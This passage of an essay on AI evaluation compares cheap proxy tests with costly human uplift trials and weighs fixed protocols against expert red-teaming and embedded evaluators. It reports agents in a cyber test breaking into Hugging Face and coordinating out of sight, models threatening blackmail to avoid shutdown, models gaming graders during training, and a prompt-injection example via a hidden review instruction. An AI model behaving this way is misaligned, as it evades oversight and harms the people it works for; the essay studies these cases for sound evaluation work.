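A faster screen would have shortened only the first part of the delay. The EPA has been moving towards automated laboratory tests and computer models, and Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Availability of NAMs in the EDSP* (2023) discusses a draft that would accept some of these in place of certain Tier 1 tests. The EPA had 1,315 pesticides to consider in 2020. If it flagged them at the same rate as the first 52, about 455 would need Tier 2 tests. Even if the EPA screened them all in a year, those 455 would face a long wait for tests that it had barely begun to order.

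AI developers can screen a model in hours, so they could build a similar queue much faster. Before relying on a screen, a company should estimate how many cases the screen will flag and reserve the staff and money to follow them up. If it can't, it should decide in advance how to treat a flagged model that nobody has time to examine.

### Triggers that move after the results

The EPA also changed its criteria after it had the data. In 2011, the Inspector General had recommended that the agency set its criteria beforehand. The EPA issued guidance that year and used it for its 2015 recommendations. Later leaders had staff reassess the data using another method, which had not gone through public comment or review by the scientific advisory panel. A draft of the new assessment proposed that none of the wildlife studies was necessary.

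The EPA applied the new method only to the 17 pesticides it had flagged for wildlife tests and not to the 35 it had cleared. Reassessing only the flagged cases biases the results even if the method is excellent, because it can't find pesticides that were wrongly cleared. The Inspector General warned that the agency could appear biased.

Critics have accused AI companies of moving their triggers too. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi objects to a change in Anthropic's higher biology threshold, which once covered models that could significantly help people develop new weapons but now covers only models that could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Zvi considers the new threshold strictly harder to reach and complains that Anthropic called the change a clarification in the system card but a revision in the policy itself. Anthropic justifies the new wording by arguing that scarce expertise is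 currently the main barrier to such weapons.

The change in wording could affect a decision. In one of Anthropic's exercises with Mythos 5.1, on defending crops against an engineered disease, seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. That looks like evidence of significant help under the old wording, but under the new one it matters more that specialists still did slightly better than generalists and noticed a technical trade-off that the model missed.

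Companies sometimes need to change a test or a trigger, and Anthropic's handling of another biology screen is a better example of how to do it. The company had come to doubt that a good score meant a design would work in a laboratory. It said it would drop the screen from future system cards, but still reported the result for Mythos 5.1 under the old criteria. A company that changes a trigger could do the same and also apply the new criteria to models it has already cleared.

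## Checking whether a cheap test predicts the costly study

A company that clears a model after a cheap test finds no problems is assuming that a costlier study would have found none either. It can check this assumption only by comparing the results of both on models that have had both.

### How to check a proxy

Take the bicycle study from the first section, with 100 novices in each group. The proxy is a written quiz on bicycle repair, which the model takes alone. To find out whether the quiz can replace the study, the researchers could proceed as follows:

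1. Choose the outcome that matters, such as the extra percentage of novices who mend their bicycle because they have the model, and the level at which the decision would change.
2. Collect models that have both a quiz score and a study result.
3. Estimate how the uplift changes with the quiz score, and how far individual models fall from that trend.
4. Use the trend to predict the uplift from new models, and write the predictions down before those models' study results arrive.
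5. Look separately at the errors for models near the decision level.

Choosing the outcome needs care, because even a precise test can have little to do with it. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) compares an AI judge's ratings of how clearly headlines described their articles with clicks in 183 real experiments. After adjusting for noise, gains in clarity explained only about 2% of the variation in gains in clicks.

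Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, writes about changes to commercial products, but the method carries over to safety tests. Each model counts as one data point, so a quiz of 10,000 questions and a study of 200 novices give a single pair of numbers if they cover only one model. Agreement between an AI grader and human graders shows that the marking is right, but not that novices mend more bicycles when they use a model with a higher mark.

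The costly study is imprecise too. With 100 people in each group and about half of them succeeding, the margin of error on the uplift is about 14 percentage points. If the true uplift varies between models with a standard deviation of 7 points, half of the variation in the study results is noise, and even a perfect quiz would show a correlation of only about 0.7. In one of Schultzberg's examples, noise in both measurements reduces a squared correlation of 0.6 to 0.24. Researchers who know how large the noise is can correct for it, and should do so before giving up on a proxy.

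### Why a correlation of 0.9 can mislead

Suppose the correlation between quiz score and uplift turns out to be 0.9, which most people would call excellent. The quiz then explains 81% of the variation in uplift. The remaining 19% has a standard deviation of √0.19, or 0.44 times the original one, so the 95% prediction interval is

±1.96 × 0.44 = ±0.85 standard deviations

If uplift varies between models with a standard deviation of 10 points, the prediction for any one model could be off by 8.5 points either way. Say the company will add safeguards if the true uplift is 20 points or more:

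| Uplift that the quiz predicts | Chance that the true uplift is 20 points or more |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Under 0.1% |
| 10 points | 1% |
| 13 points | 5% |
| 16 points | 18% |
| 19 points | 41% |

The quiz easily distinguishes between models at 5 and 20 points, but it is little help within a few points of the threshold, where the company most needs it.

These figures assume that the researchers know the trend exactly. If they estimate it from ten models, the interval widens to about ±11 points for a model with an average quiz score and about ±13 for one that scores two standard deviations higher, as a new model often will. With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.9 is compatible with a true correlation from about 0.62 to 0.98.

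A high correlation can also arise when the two tests have no particular connection, because newer models tend to be better at almost everything. If quiz score and uplift each correlate at 0.95 with a model's release date, and nothing else links them, they will correlate at about 0.9 with each other (0.95 × 0.95). A test of an unrelated skill, such as translating French poetry, would predict uplift equally well if its scores correlated as strongly with release date.

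Schultzberg constructs a similar case from two groups of product changes. The test predicts nothing within either group, but when the groups are pooled, the correlation is again 0.9 (a squared correlation of 0.81). A decision rule built on the pooled data was designed to have an error rate of 5% among the changes it approved, but the actual rate in the weaker group was 10.6%.

Researchers can check for this problem by comparing models of similar general ability, or by testing whether the quiz predicts uplift better than the release date does. For example, if a developer removed everything about bicycles from a new model's training data, a good quiz should detect the change, which no one could infer from the release date.

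### Biology: a trial with few successes

Most of the automatically graded question sets that companies use in biology have no matching study of people. The largest public trial that bears on them took place in a Massachusetts laboratory in the summer of 2025. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on five tasks that together model making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the work didn't know which group it came from.

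Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without. None of these differences was statistically significant in the full group. The AI group also did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

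The same generation of models had done very well on written questions. Hong and colleagues chose the models for their scores on three benchmarks, which cover laboratory protocols, virology and cloning. They also cite earlier work in which leading models outperformed experts on similar questions. Anyone who took those scores at face value would have expected the models to help novices a great deal.

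In a companion survey, experts and skilled forecasters predicted success rates of 27% with AI and 12% without, a ratio of 2.25. The trial doesn't rule out that ratio, since its interval for the main outcome runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes, it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The trial is stronger evidence against the predicted gain of 15 percentage points, because the observed difference was −1.4 points with a margin of error of very roughly 8. A company whose threshold is a ratio could therefore reach a different conclusion from one whose threshold is a number of points.

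The trial provides only one pair of results for checking whether question sets predict uplift. Participants could switch between models, and GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 both came out before the trial ended, so the trial can't show how uplift rises with a model's score.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap. Written questions may not test hands-on skill, and both groups did rate YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Novices may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. The researchers warn against treating their result as the worst case, since people with more practice or better tools might get more help from the models.

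### Medicine: good models, confused users

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., *Nature Medicine*, 2026) tested the same models with and without people. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios from everyday life and asked them to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

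| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| AI-simulated people using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| Real people using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a chatbot chose the right course of action about as often as people with one, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

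Accuracy dropped at two points. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations, often because the user had left out a symptom. Users then often failed to pick the right suggestion from the two or so a model typically offered.

Bean and colleagues also checked two cheaper proxies. The first was a set of 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, about the same conditions as the scenarios. The models' exam scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did using the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%. The second proxy replaced the participants with an AI model playing a patient. These simulated patients varied too little. In 26 of 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten chose the right course of action or all ten chose wrongly. Where the rate of correct choices differed by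 10 points between two scenarios in the simulation, it differed by only 2 or 3 points among real people. Simulated and real results for naming conditions were unrelated.

The study included only three models, which is too few to show whether a proxy could rank models correctly. The 30 combinations therefore mainly show that the proxies can't predict which scenarios people will find hard. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms.

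### Software: a slowdown, then a trial that few wanted to join

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR with 16 developers. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they knew well, and the researchers randomly allowed or banned AI tools for each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with it (95% interval from 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed AI had cut their time by 20%.

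Leading models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, which makes the slowdown surprising. One possible reason is that the benchmark's scoring scripts pass work that a project's maintainers would reject. METR (2026) tested this in March by asking four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects to review 296 AI-written solutions, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed human solutions that their projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. On that scale, the models scored about 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the scripts, and the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the scripts.

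The models had one attempt each and no feedback, so METR doesn't present this as a limit on what they can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the maintainers covered only 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems.

The scripts can also reject correct solutions, and OpenAI's audit, discussed in an earlier section, found tests that do this. METR's maintainers found a wrongly rejected solution for only one of the 27 problems they checked. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI looked at problems that models often failed, and a faulty test doesn't change the result if the model's solution is wrong anyway.

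METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 new developers took 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

METR considers both estimates unreliable. It had lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. The trial probably missed the people and tasks that AI helps most, so the true gain is probably larger than measured.

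METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) describes a pilot that avoids this difficulty. All participants had eight hours to make the same model-training program run faster, and the researchers randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, so nobody had to work without AI. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which made them 1.8 times as fast. However, the pilot measures only the gain from one model to the next, not the total gain from AI.

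Asking people is much cheaper than any of these studies. In a survey by METR (2026) in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group when asked how much more valuable AI made their work, possibly because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees gave estimates of up to 12 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR, which had spent eleven weeks examining the company's data, considered the polls very weak evidence and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That estimate rests partly on another proxy, an index of easily checked tasks, which METR says could overstate the real improvement. Outsiders can't easily judge by how much, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence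 that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Counting output is also easy. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study of more than 100,000 developers, in which the gains with AI agents that work alongside developers were smaller on measures closer to finished software. Developers using these agents wrote 741% more lines of code and submitted 65% more changes for review, but released only 20% more software.

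### Which way the proxies erred

In all three fields, the cheap test overstated how useful AI was to its users, although the evidence in biology is weak. Whether this error is safe depends on the claim the test is used to support.

| Cheap measure | Costlier outcome | Direction of the error | Where the error is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology question sets | Novices' success in a laboratory | Probably too high | Safe for deciding on safeguards against misuse, at the price of some unnecessary ones |
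| Exam questions and simulated patients | People's own medical decisions | Too high | Unsafe for claiming that a chatbot helps patients |
| Scripted scores on software tasks | Maintainers' approval | Too high by about 24 points | Safe for judging danger, unsafe for promising savings |
| Developers' own estimates | Measured working time | Too high, and wrong about whether AI helped at all | Safe for judging danger, unsafe for promising savings |

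Proxies can also understate what a model can do, for example when elicitation is poor. A user who can spot a model's mistakes might get more out of it than its score suggests. Hong and colleagues point out that experts can correct errors that novices may not notice, so a result for novices may understate how much the model would help a trained biologist.

The costly study can understate a risk. METR ran its developer trials partly to learn how much AI speeds up AI research, which some companies treat as a dangerous capability. The second trial probably understated the speedup, so a company that relied on it could have underestimated how close it was to a capability threshold.

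### Few pairs, and ageing ones

The biology trial gives one pair of results for a mixture of models. The medical study covers three models, and the maintainers' review covers five. METR's two developer trials cover the tools of early and late 2025, but the second is unreliable. Nobody seems to have published a study calibrating biology question sets against uplift trials across several models. According to Hong and colleagues, most earlier studies of AI help in a physical laboratory had ten participants or fewer.

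Benchmark scores are much easier to produce than results from trials with people. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that Scale AI developed with the US government's testing centre. A research lead at Scale said the team wanted to study how much uplift a novice can get from a model. Scale has tested about 30 models, and the best answered roughly 67% of the questions correctly. FedScoop mentions no trial with novices, so there is no measured uplift to compare with these scores.

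The costly results that do exist are getting old:

| Study | When researchers collected the data | Publication | Age of the data at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical chatbots | August to October 2024 | February 2026 | 25 months |
| METR's first developer trial | February to June 2025 | July 2025 | 17 months |
| Laboratory biology | June to August 2025 | February 2026 | 15 months |

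Evaluators can still use an old trial to assess a new model if they run the same cheap test on the new model and the models from the trial. If the scores are similar, the trial is a reasonable guide. If the new model scores far higher, the trial shows only what happened at lower scores, and extending the trend to the new model is a guess. Developers would have to keep old models available for this comparison, which they don't always do.

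Users' experience with AI also changes. Participants in the biology trial had four hours of training in using it, and many novices today will have had far more practice.

### When a proxy may carry a decision

Schultzberg proposes that a company approve a change if the cheap test predicts a good outcome with enough confidence, reject it if the test predicts a bad outcome with enough confidence, and otherwise run a real experiment. In the main example, the squared correlation is 0.6 and the company accepts a 10% risk of error. It can then approve 14% of changes and reject 6% on the cheap test alone, and the other 80% still need the experiment.

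That company knows exactly how test scores relate to outcomes, but a real company has to estimate the relationship. In simulations with 100 past cases and a target error rate of 5%, the true error rate exceeded the target a fifth of the time. AI evaluators have far fewer than 100 past cases, so they should expect a proxy to decide only the clearest new cases.

A proxy is more useful within a single evaluation, where researchers can correct its results. *The Measurement Revolution?* (Dell and Rambachan, 2026), a review of measurement in economics, explains that researchers can draw valid conclusions from biased AI measurements if they also have accurate ones for a random sample. Suppose a script passes 60% of a model's 1,000 solutions. Experts review a random 100 of them and accept 55. The script passes 53 of those 55 and eight that the experts reject, for a total of 61. It therefore overstates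 the acceptance rate by 6 points, and the corrected estimate for all 1,000 solutions is 54%. The margin of error is about 7 points, compared with about 10 for the experts' 100 reviews alone.

This works because the 100 solutions are a random sample of the 1,000. A new model isn't a random draw from the older ones, so predicting its uplift from theirs requires assuming the relationship still holds. Dell and Rambachan want researchers to state such assumptions precisely and check the ones they can.

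A proxy with no matching study can still be a good reason to add temporary safeguards or run a costlier test. Before a company lets a proxy settle a decision by itself, five conditions seem reasonable:

1. **The whole prediction interval is on one side of the threshold.** In the bicycle example, with ten earlier models and a new one that scores well above them, the company could skip safeguards only if the quiz predicted an uplift of 7 points or less.
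2. **The earlier studies match the case.** They should involve the same risk, the same kind of user and similar tools. Results for undergraduates with a chatbot say little about trained chemists with an agent.
3. **The proxy has predicted new results in advance, and better than a general measure of ability does.** Three correct predictions out of three are encouraging, but a coin toss would also manage that one time in eight if each prediction is only whether a model will land above or below the threshold.
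4. **If evaluators know only the direction of the error, they use the proxy in one direction.** A low score on a test that reliably overstates danger is reassuring, while a high score means that somebody should look further. For claims that a model helps people, a high score on a test that overstates the benefit isn't enough.
5. **Costly studies continue for a random share of the cases that the proxy decides.** Otherwise the company stops seeing outcomes for exactly those cases and can't tell when the proxy stops working. It should also repeat the calibration once a new model scores higher than every model in the earlier studies.

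## Choosing between a fixed protocol and expert-led assessment

Evaluators can compare a new model with older ones only if they test all of them in the same way, but if they must always run the same test, they can't investigate unexpected results.

A fixed protocol sets the tasks, settings and scoring in advance, so that any competent tester can repeat it. For a shop's chatbot, it might consist of 200 requests for a discount code and a script that counts how often the chatbot gives one. In an expert-led assessment, experts decide what to try next based on what they have just found. A tester might notice that the chatbot reads customer reviews before it answers, and get a code by hiding an instruction in a review, which none of the 200 requests would have tested.

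| | Fixed protocol | Expert-led assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparability | High, if testers really use the same settings | Low, because each team takes its own path |
| Legal defensibility | Strong on equal treatment, weak if the test misses the risk | Depends on how well the experts recorded their choices |
| Cost | High to build, low to repeat | High every time |
| Speed | Hours or days once the test exists | Days for a first finding, months for a thorough account |
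| Resistance to training for the test | Low if the tasks are public, better if they are secret | High, because developers can't predict what experts will try |
| Power to find unforeseen dangers | Very low | High, though it varies with the experts |

The least obvious advantage of a fixed protocol is that it makes decisions easier to defend legally. Suppose a regulator restricts one company's model because experts found a weakness in it, and clears a rival's model after another team spent the same amount of time testing for other weaknesses. The first company's lawyers will ask whether the rival's model has the same weakness, and nobody will know. With a fixed protocol, the regulator could compare the two models' scores on the same tests. Equal treatment is a general principle of EU law, so a European regulator needs to be able to answer the lawyers' question.

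A fixed protocol loses some of this advantage if it is secret, because outsiders can't check whether officials treat developers alike. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) complains that almost nobody knows what is in the American framework for testing frontier models. The government gave the group Protect Democracy 132 pages of records about the framework, but Marcus thinks they revealed very little.

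### What fixed tests can establish

DualChem, Scale AI's chemistry benchmark from the previous section, is a good example of a fixed test. Experts wrote its 600 questions, and reviewers with doctorates checked them. According to FedScoop, models typically answer about 50% correctly, and the best score is 67%. The margin of error on a score of 50% is about 4 percentage points, so chance can't explain a 17-point gap. Red-team reports on two models would rarely support such a clear comparison.

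The benchmark also showed that models often answered a question even after recognizing that it could have a harmful use, a pattern an evaluator could easily miss in a few conversations. The researchers had expected more refusals where the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such relationship.

Scale keeps the questions private, which makes the scores harder to inflate, but outsiders can't audit the questions as they did with SWE-Bench Pro. A developer could still train a model on similar chemistry questions. The benchmark covers only chemistry, which the government chose as the first subject. Scale says it could build similar tests in any field the government cares about, though it has a commercial interest in doing so.

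Even a shared set of questions doesn't guarantee comparable results. In late 2024 the American, British and Singaporean AI institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the first joint exercise for an international network of such bodies. They tested its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method affected the results. Later exercises also covered AI agents.

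Suppose institutes in two countries ask a model the same questions, and it would get 80% right if it could finish every answer. One institute sets a lower limit on answer length, which cuts off a tenth of the answers. If those answers are marked wrong and their questions are no harder than the rest, the model's score there is 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%. A policy with a 75% threshold would then require safeguards in one country but not the other. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* points out that the prompt format, the settings and the software around the model are part of what a test measures.

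A protocol therefore has to specify all of these, and testers have to publish them, but few do. In cases where a developer and an outside tester had both reported a result, Reuel and colleagues found that the outside testers had filled in 16.6% of the basic fields needed to reproduce it and the developers had filled in none.

Agents are harder to test with a fixed protocol. *How can we best evaluate agentic AI* (Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a Brookings–Carnegie Mellon workshop, which concluded that many existing practices suit agents poorly because agents act over time and pursue open-ended goals. Two agents that start with the same step can face quite different situations by the tenth.

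### What experts find, and what they miss

In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that its red-teamers had found ways around the safeguards of every system they had tested. Under a fixed protocol that tried only known attacks, any system whose developer had already blocked those attacks would have passed. The institute also reported that the time its experts needed had risen from minutes to hours for some newer models. Expert time is a rough measure, but it gives readers some basis for comparing models.

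Experts inside a company can also examine how a model changes during development. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results. During this training, models could increasingly favour what the grader seemed to reward over what the user had asked for. A standard test of the finished model would have shown only the final behaviour.

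The investigation of the Hugging Face attack is a recent example of expert-led assessment. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cyber test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit investigated and reported that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack after exchanging messages on an unauthorized message board. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. There was no fixed test for this behavior because nobody had expected it.

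But the investigators had only six days on site. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An expert-led assessment can therefore depend on unvalidated tools.

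Experts can also steer a model towards the result they are looking for. In a 2025 Anthropic study, models read fictional emails showing that an employee planned to shut them down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* quotes the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, on how his team closed off the models' other options. If a model tried to email the chief executive, they added a line saying that he was on a plane. The result still shows that models can behave this way, and Lynch wanted a shocking demonstration to educate people. But readers need to know how many options the researchers closed off, and most press coverage left out how hard they had tried to get the result.

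Evaluators can get a rough idea of what experts have missed by having two teams work separately. Suppose one team finds 12 weaknesses, the other finds 10, and 6 are the same. Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate the size of animal populations:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

The two teams have found 16 different weaknesses out of an estimated 20, so about four remain. If they had found only two weaknesses in common, the estimated total would be 60, and they would have missed about 40. The method assumes that the teams work independently and that all the weaknesses are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, so the true total is probably higher than the estimate. Using two teams also costs twice as much as using one, so the method makes most sense for the highest risks.

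### How other regulated fields choose

Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* draws on experts' accounts of how eight regulated fields test for risk. It places civil aviation, medical devices, nuclear energy and pharmaceuticals at the strict end, with detailed standards that a product must meet before use. Such testing gives strong assurance, but it is expensive and slow to adapt. It also depends on decades of experience with documented failures, which AI evaluators don't have.

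Cybersecurity and bank stress testing are more adaptive, and regulators may use the results more to learn about risks than to trigger enforcement. The experts also warned that early choices about testing are hard to undo. Microsoft sells AI and has an interest in flexible rules, but the trade-offs the experts described apply regardless of who reports them.

Bank stress tests are the closest parallel to the choice in AI, because they combine a fixed scenario with judgment. The US Federal Reserve first ran them in 2009, on the 19 largest American bank groups, and found that ten needed about $75 billion more capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses). The annual test now works roughly like this:

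1. The Fed publishes an imaginary recession. In the 2025 scenario, unemployment rose to 10% and house prices fell by about a third.
2. Each bank submits detailed data on its loans and investments.
3. The Fed uses its own models to project every bank's losses over nine quarters.
4. The projected fall in a bank's capital determines how much extra capital it must hold.

Say a bank starts with capital worth 12% of its risk-weighted assets, and the model projects a fall to 8.5%. The bank's buffer is those 3.5 percentage points plus a year of planned dividends, with a minimum of 2.5 points. The Fed applies the same recession and the same models to every bank, so it can defend setting different buffers for different banks. Because the test sets a binding requirement, it is less purely exploratory than Microsoft's grouping suggests.

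The Fed used to add more judgment. It could reject a bank's plan to pay dividends or buy back shares because the bank managed its risks poorly, even if its numbers were good enough. It rejected Citigroup's plan on these grounds in 2014. This power let supervisors act on weaknesses that the models didn't cover, but a bank couldn't calculate beforehand whether it would pass. In 2019 the Fed gave up the power for most large banks.

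The Fed has also had to decide how much to reveal. For years it published the scenario but not the full details of its models, partly because banks could otherwise buy assets whose risks the models underestimated. Banks objected that they couldn't check the models for mistakes, and in October 2025 the Fed proposed to publish them. Publishing a test and then leaving it alone has gone badly before. The regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge American mortgage companies, had published its stress test in detail and barely updated it. Both companies were still passing a few months before the government took them over in September 2008.

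An AI regulator could likewise publish the kind of task and the scoring rules but keep the individual tasks secret. One weakness in the parallel is that a model that recognizes a test may change its behaviour, whereas testing a bank's loans doesn't make them perform better.

### The argument over prescriptive rules

Developers have objected that detailed testing rules freeze methods that are still changing. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, criticizes a draft of the European Code that would have required developers to commit a set percentage of engineering hours. It argues that such a rule would lock in current approaches instead of rewarding better ones, such as automated red-teaming. A rule based on hours does give companies little reason to find faster methods.

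But the same paper argues against giving outside evaluators "non-restrictive" access and enough time, engineering support and computing budget. It favors alternatives such as rewards for people who report flaws after release. If regulators accepted both objections, they would have neither a fixed test nor experts with enough access to replace one. The final Code mostly gives examples of rigorous methods and leaves the choice to companies, which answers the first objection but makes it harder to treat companies equally.

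In *The Law of Evaluation*, Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that neither benchmarks nor red-teaming can establish how a system will perform in use. They want evaluation to continue after deployment, combining pilots, randomized trials, quality checks and performance measurement according to the risk. They also argue that American laws on agency performance, evidence and procurement already provide for this duty, so Congress doesn't need to create it. Current federal guidance on high-impact AI requires agencies to test systems in realistic conditions before use, have an independent reviewer look for gaps in the impact assessment, and monitor for changes afterwards.

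In the opening example, a law school nearly bought an AI system under a contract that forbade any "test or review" of it. The school had the clause removed at the last minute. A federal agency buying a high-stakes system would have had to refuse such a clause.

These laws cover what agencies buy and use, so they don't give a regulator power over a model's public release. Ho and colleagues hope to influence private evaluation too, but companies have no equivalent legal duty. Their argument still makes the choice of a first test less critical. A regulator that will see evidence from real use in three months can accept a rougher test now if it can still restrict the system then.

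### Evaluators inside the companies

Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have started letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. The main reason, according to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), is that testing only the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on a company's monitoring and procedures as on the model.

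Anthropic announced the first partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture, on 18 September. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) promises evaluators access comparable to an employee's, so they can watch models in training, follow decisions and talk to staff. In October, Anthropic gave similar access to six METR researchers. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, Anthropic waived its right to block METR's publications. It can still ask METR to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

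OpenAI's first phase, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at OpenAI investigating whether models try to undermine controls on themselves or their successors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes the other three projects. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

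Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company hasn't approved. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but thinks the programme falls well short of Altman's promise.

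Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises a more basic objection, that giving evaluators access does not by itself produce evidence. Evaluators must also choose a clear question, use a method that could give an unwelcome answer, and be able to publish enough for others to judge the result.

METR's heavily redacted October assessment of Anthropic illustrates the last condition. Anthropic made the redactions to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that they depended on redacted material, and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions but accepted that they make the work harder to check. He also said the assessment was separate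 from the embedded programme, so different terms may govern how much METR can publish from now on.

Even a team with full access may be too small to use all of it. Anthropic compares its arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that banks get whole teams of examiners and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Apollo's six evaluators will have about 100 person-weeks at OpenAI, roughly four times what the same team would have in 20 business days. That is enough time to investigate a few focused questions, but not everything a large company does.

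Independence is also a problem. On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work, though Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. Accenture also promotes Anthropic's products to businesses, so it probably wouldn't meet the letter's standard. METR takes no payment from AI companies, but NPR notes that it has disclosed that it uses their models for free and that some of its staff have close personal relationships with their employees.

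### A mixture that could work

Chowdhury and Kumar, in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world*, suggest using red-teaming early, to find out how a system fails, and benchmarks later, when evaluators know what to measure. A release assessment can use both methods if evaluators turn each year's discoveries into the next year's fixed tasks. Six evaluators with 20 business days could divide their 24 person-weeks as follows.

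**A small fixed core (5 person-weeks).** The evaluators run the same secret tasks on every developer's model, with the same settings and computing budget. A regulator can then compare the scores, and developers know what minimum they must meet. The core fails when models score near the maximum or developers learn what is in it. Replacing ten of the 40 tasks each year would slow both problems and leave 30 for comparison with the year before. If every institution adds its favourite test, running the larger core will soon use up the experts' time.

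**Free expert time (15 person-weeks).** The experts decide where to look, using the core results as one source of ideas. A tired or badly matched team may find nothing, and readers may take this as good news. Experts who work with the same company for years may become reluctant to embarrass it. Rotating some of the team helps with both problems, but the field is so small that replacements may be hard to find.

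**Recording and disclosure (4 person-weeks).** Experts can't say in advance what they will try, but they can keep a record as they go. It should cover:

- every line of inquiry, including the ones that led nowhere, with the hours spent on each
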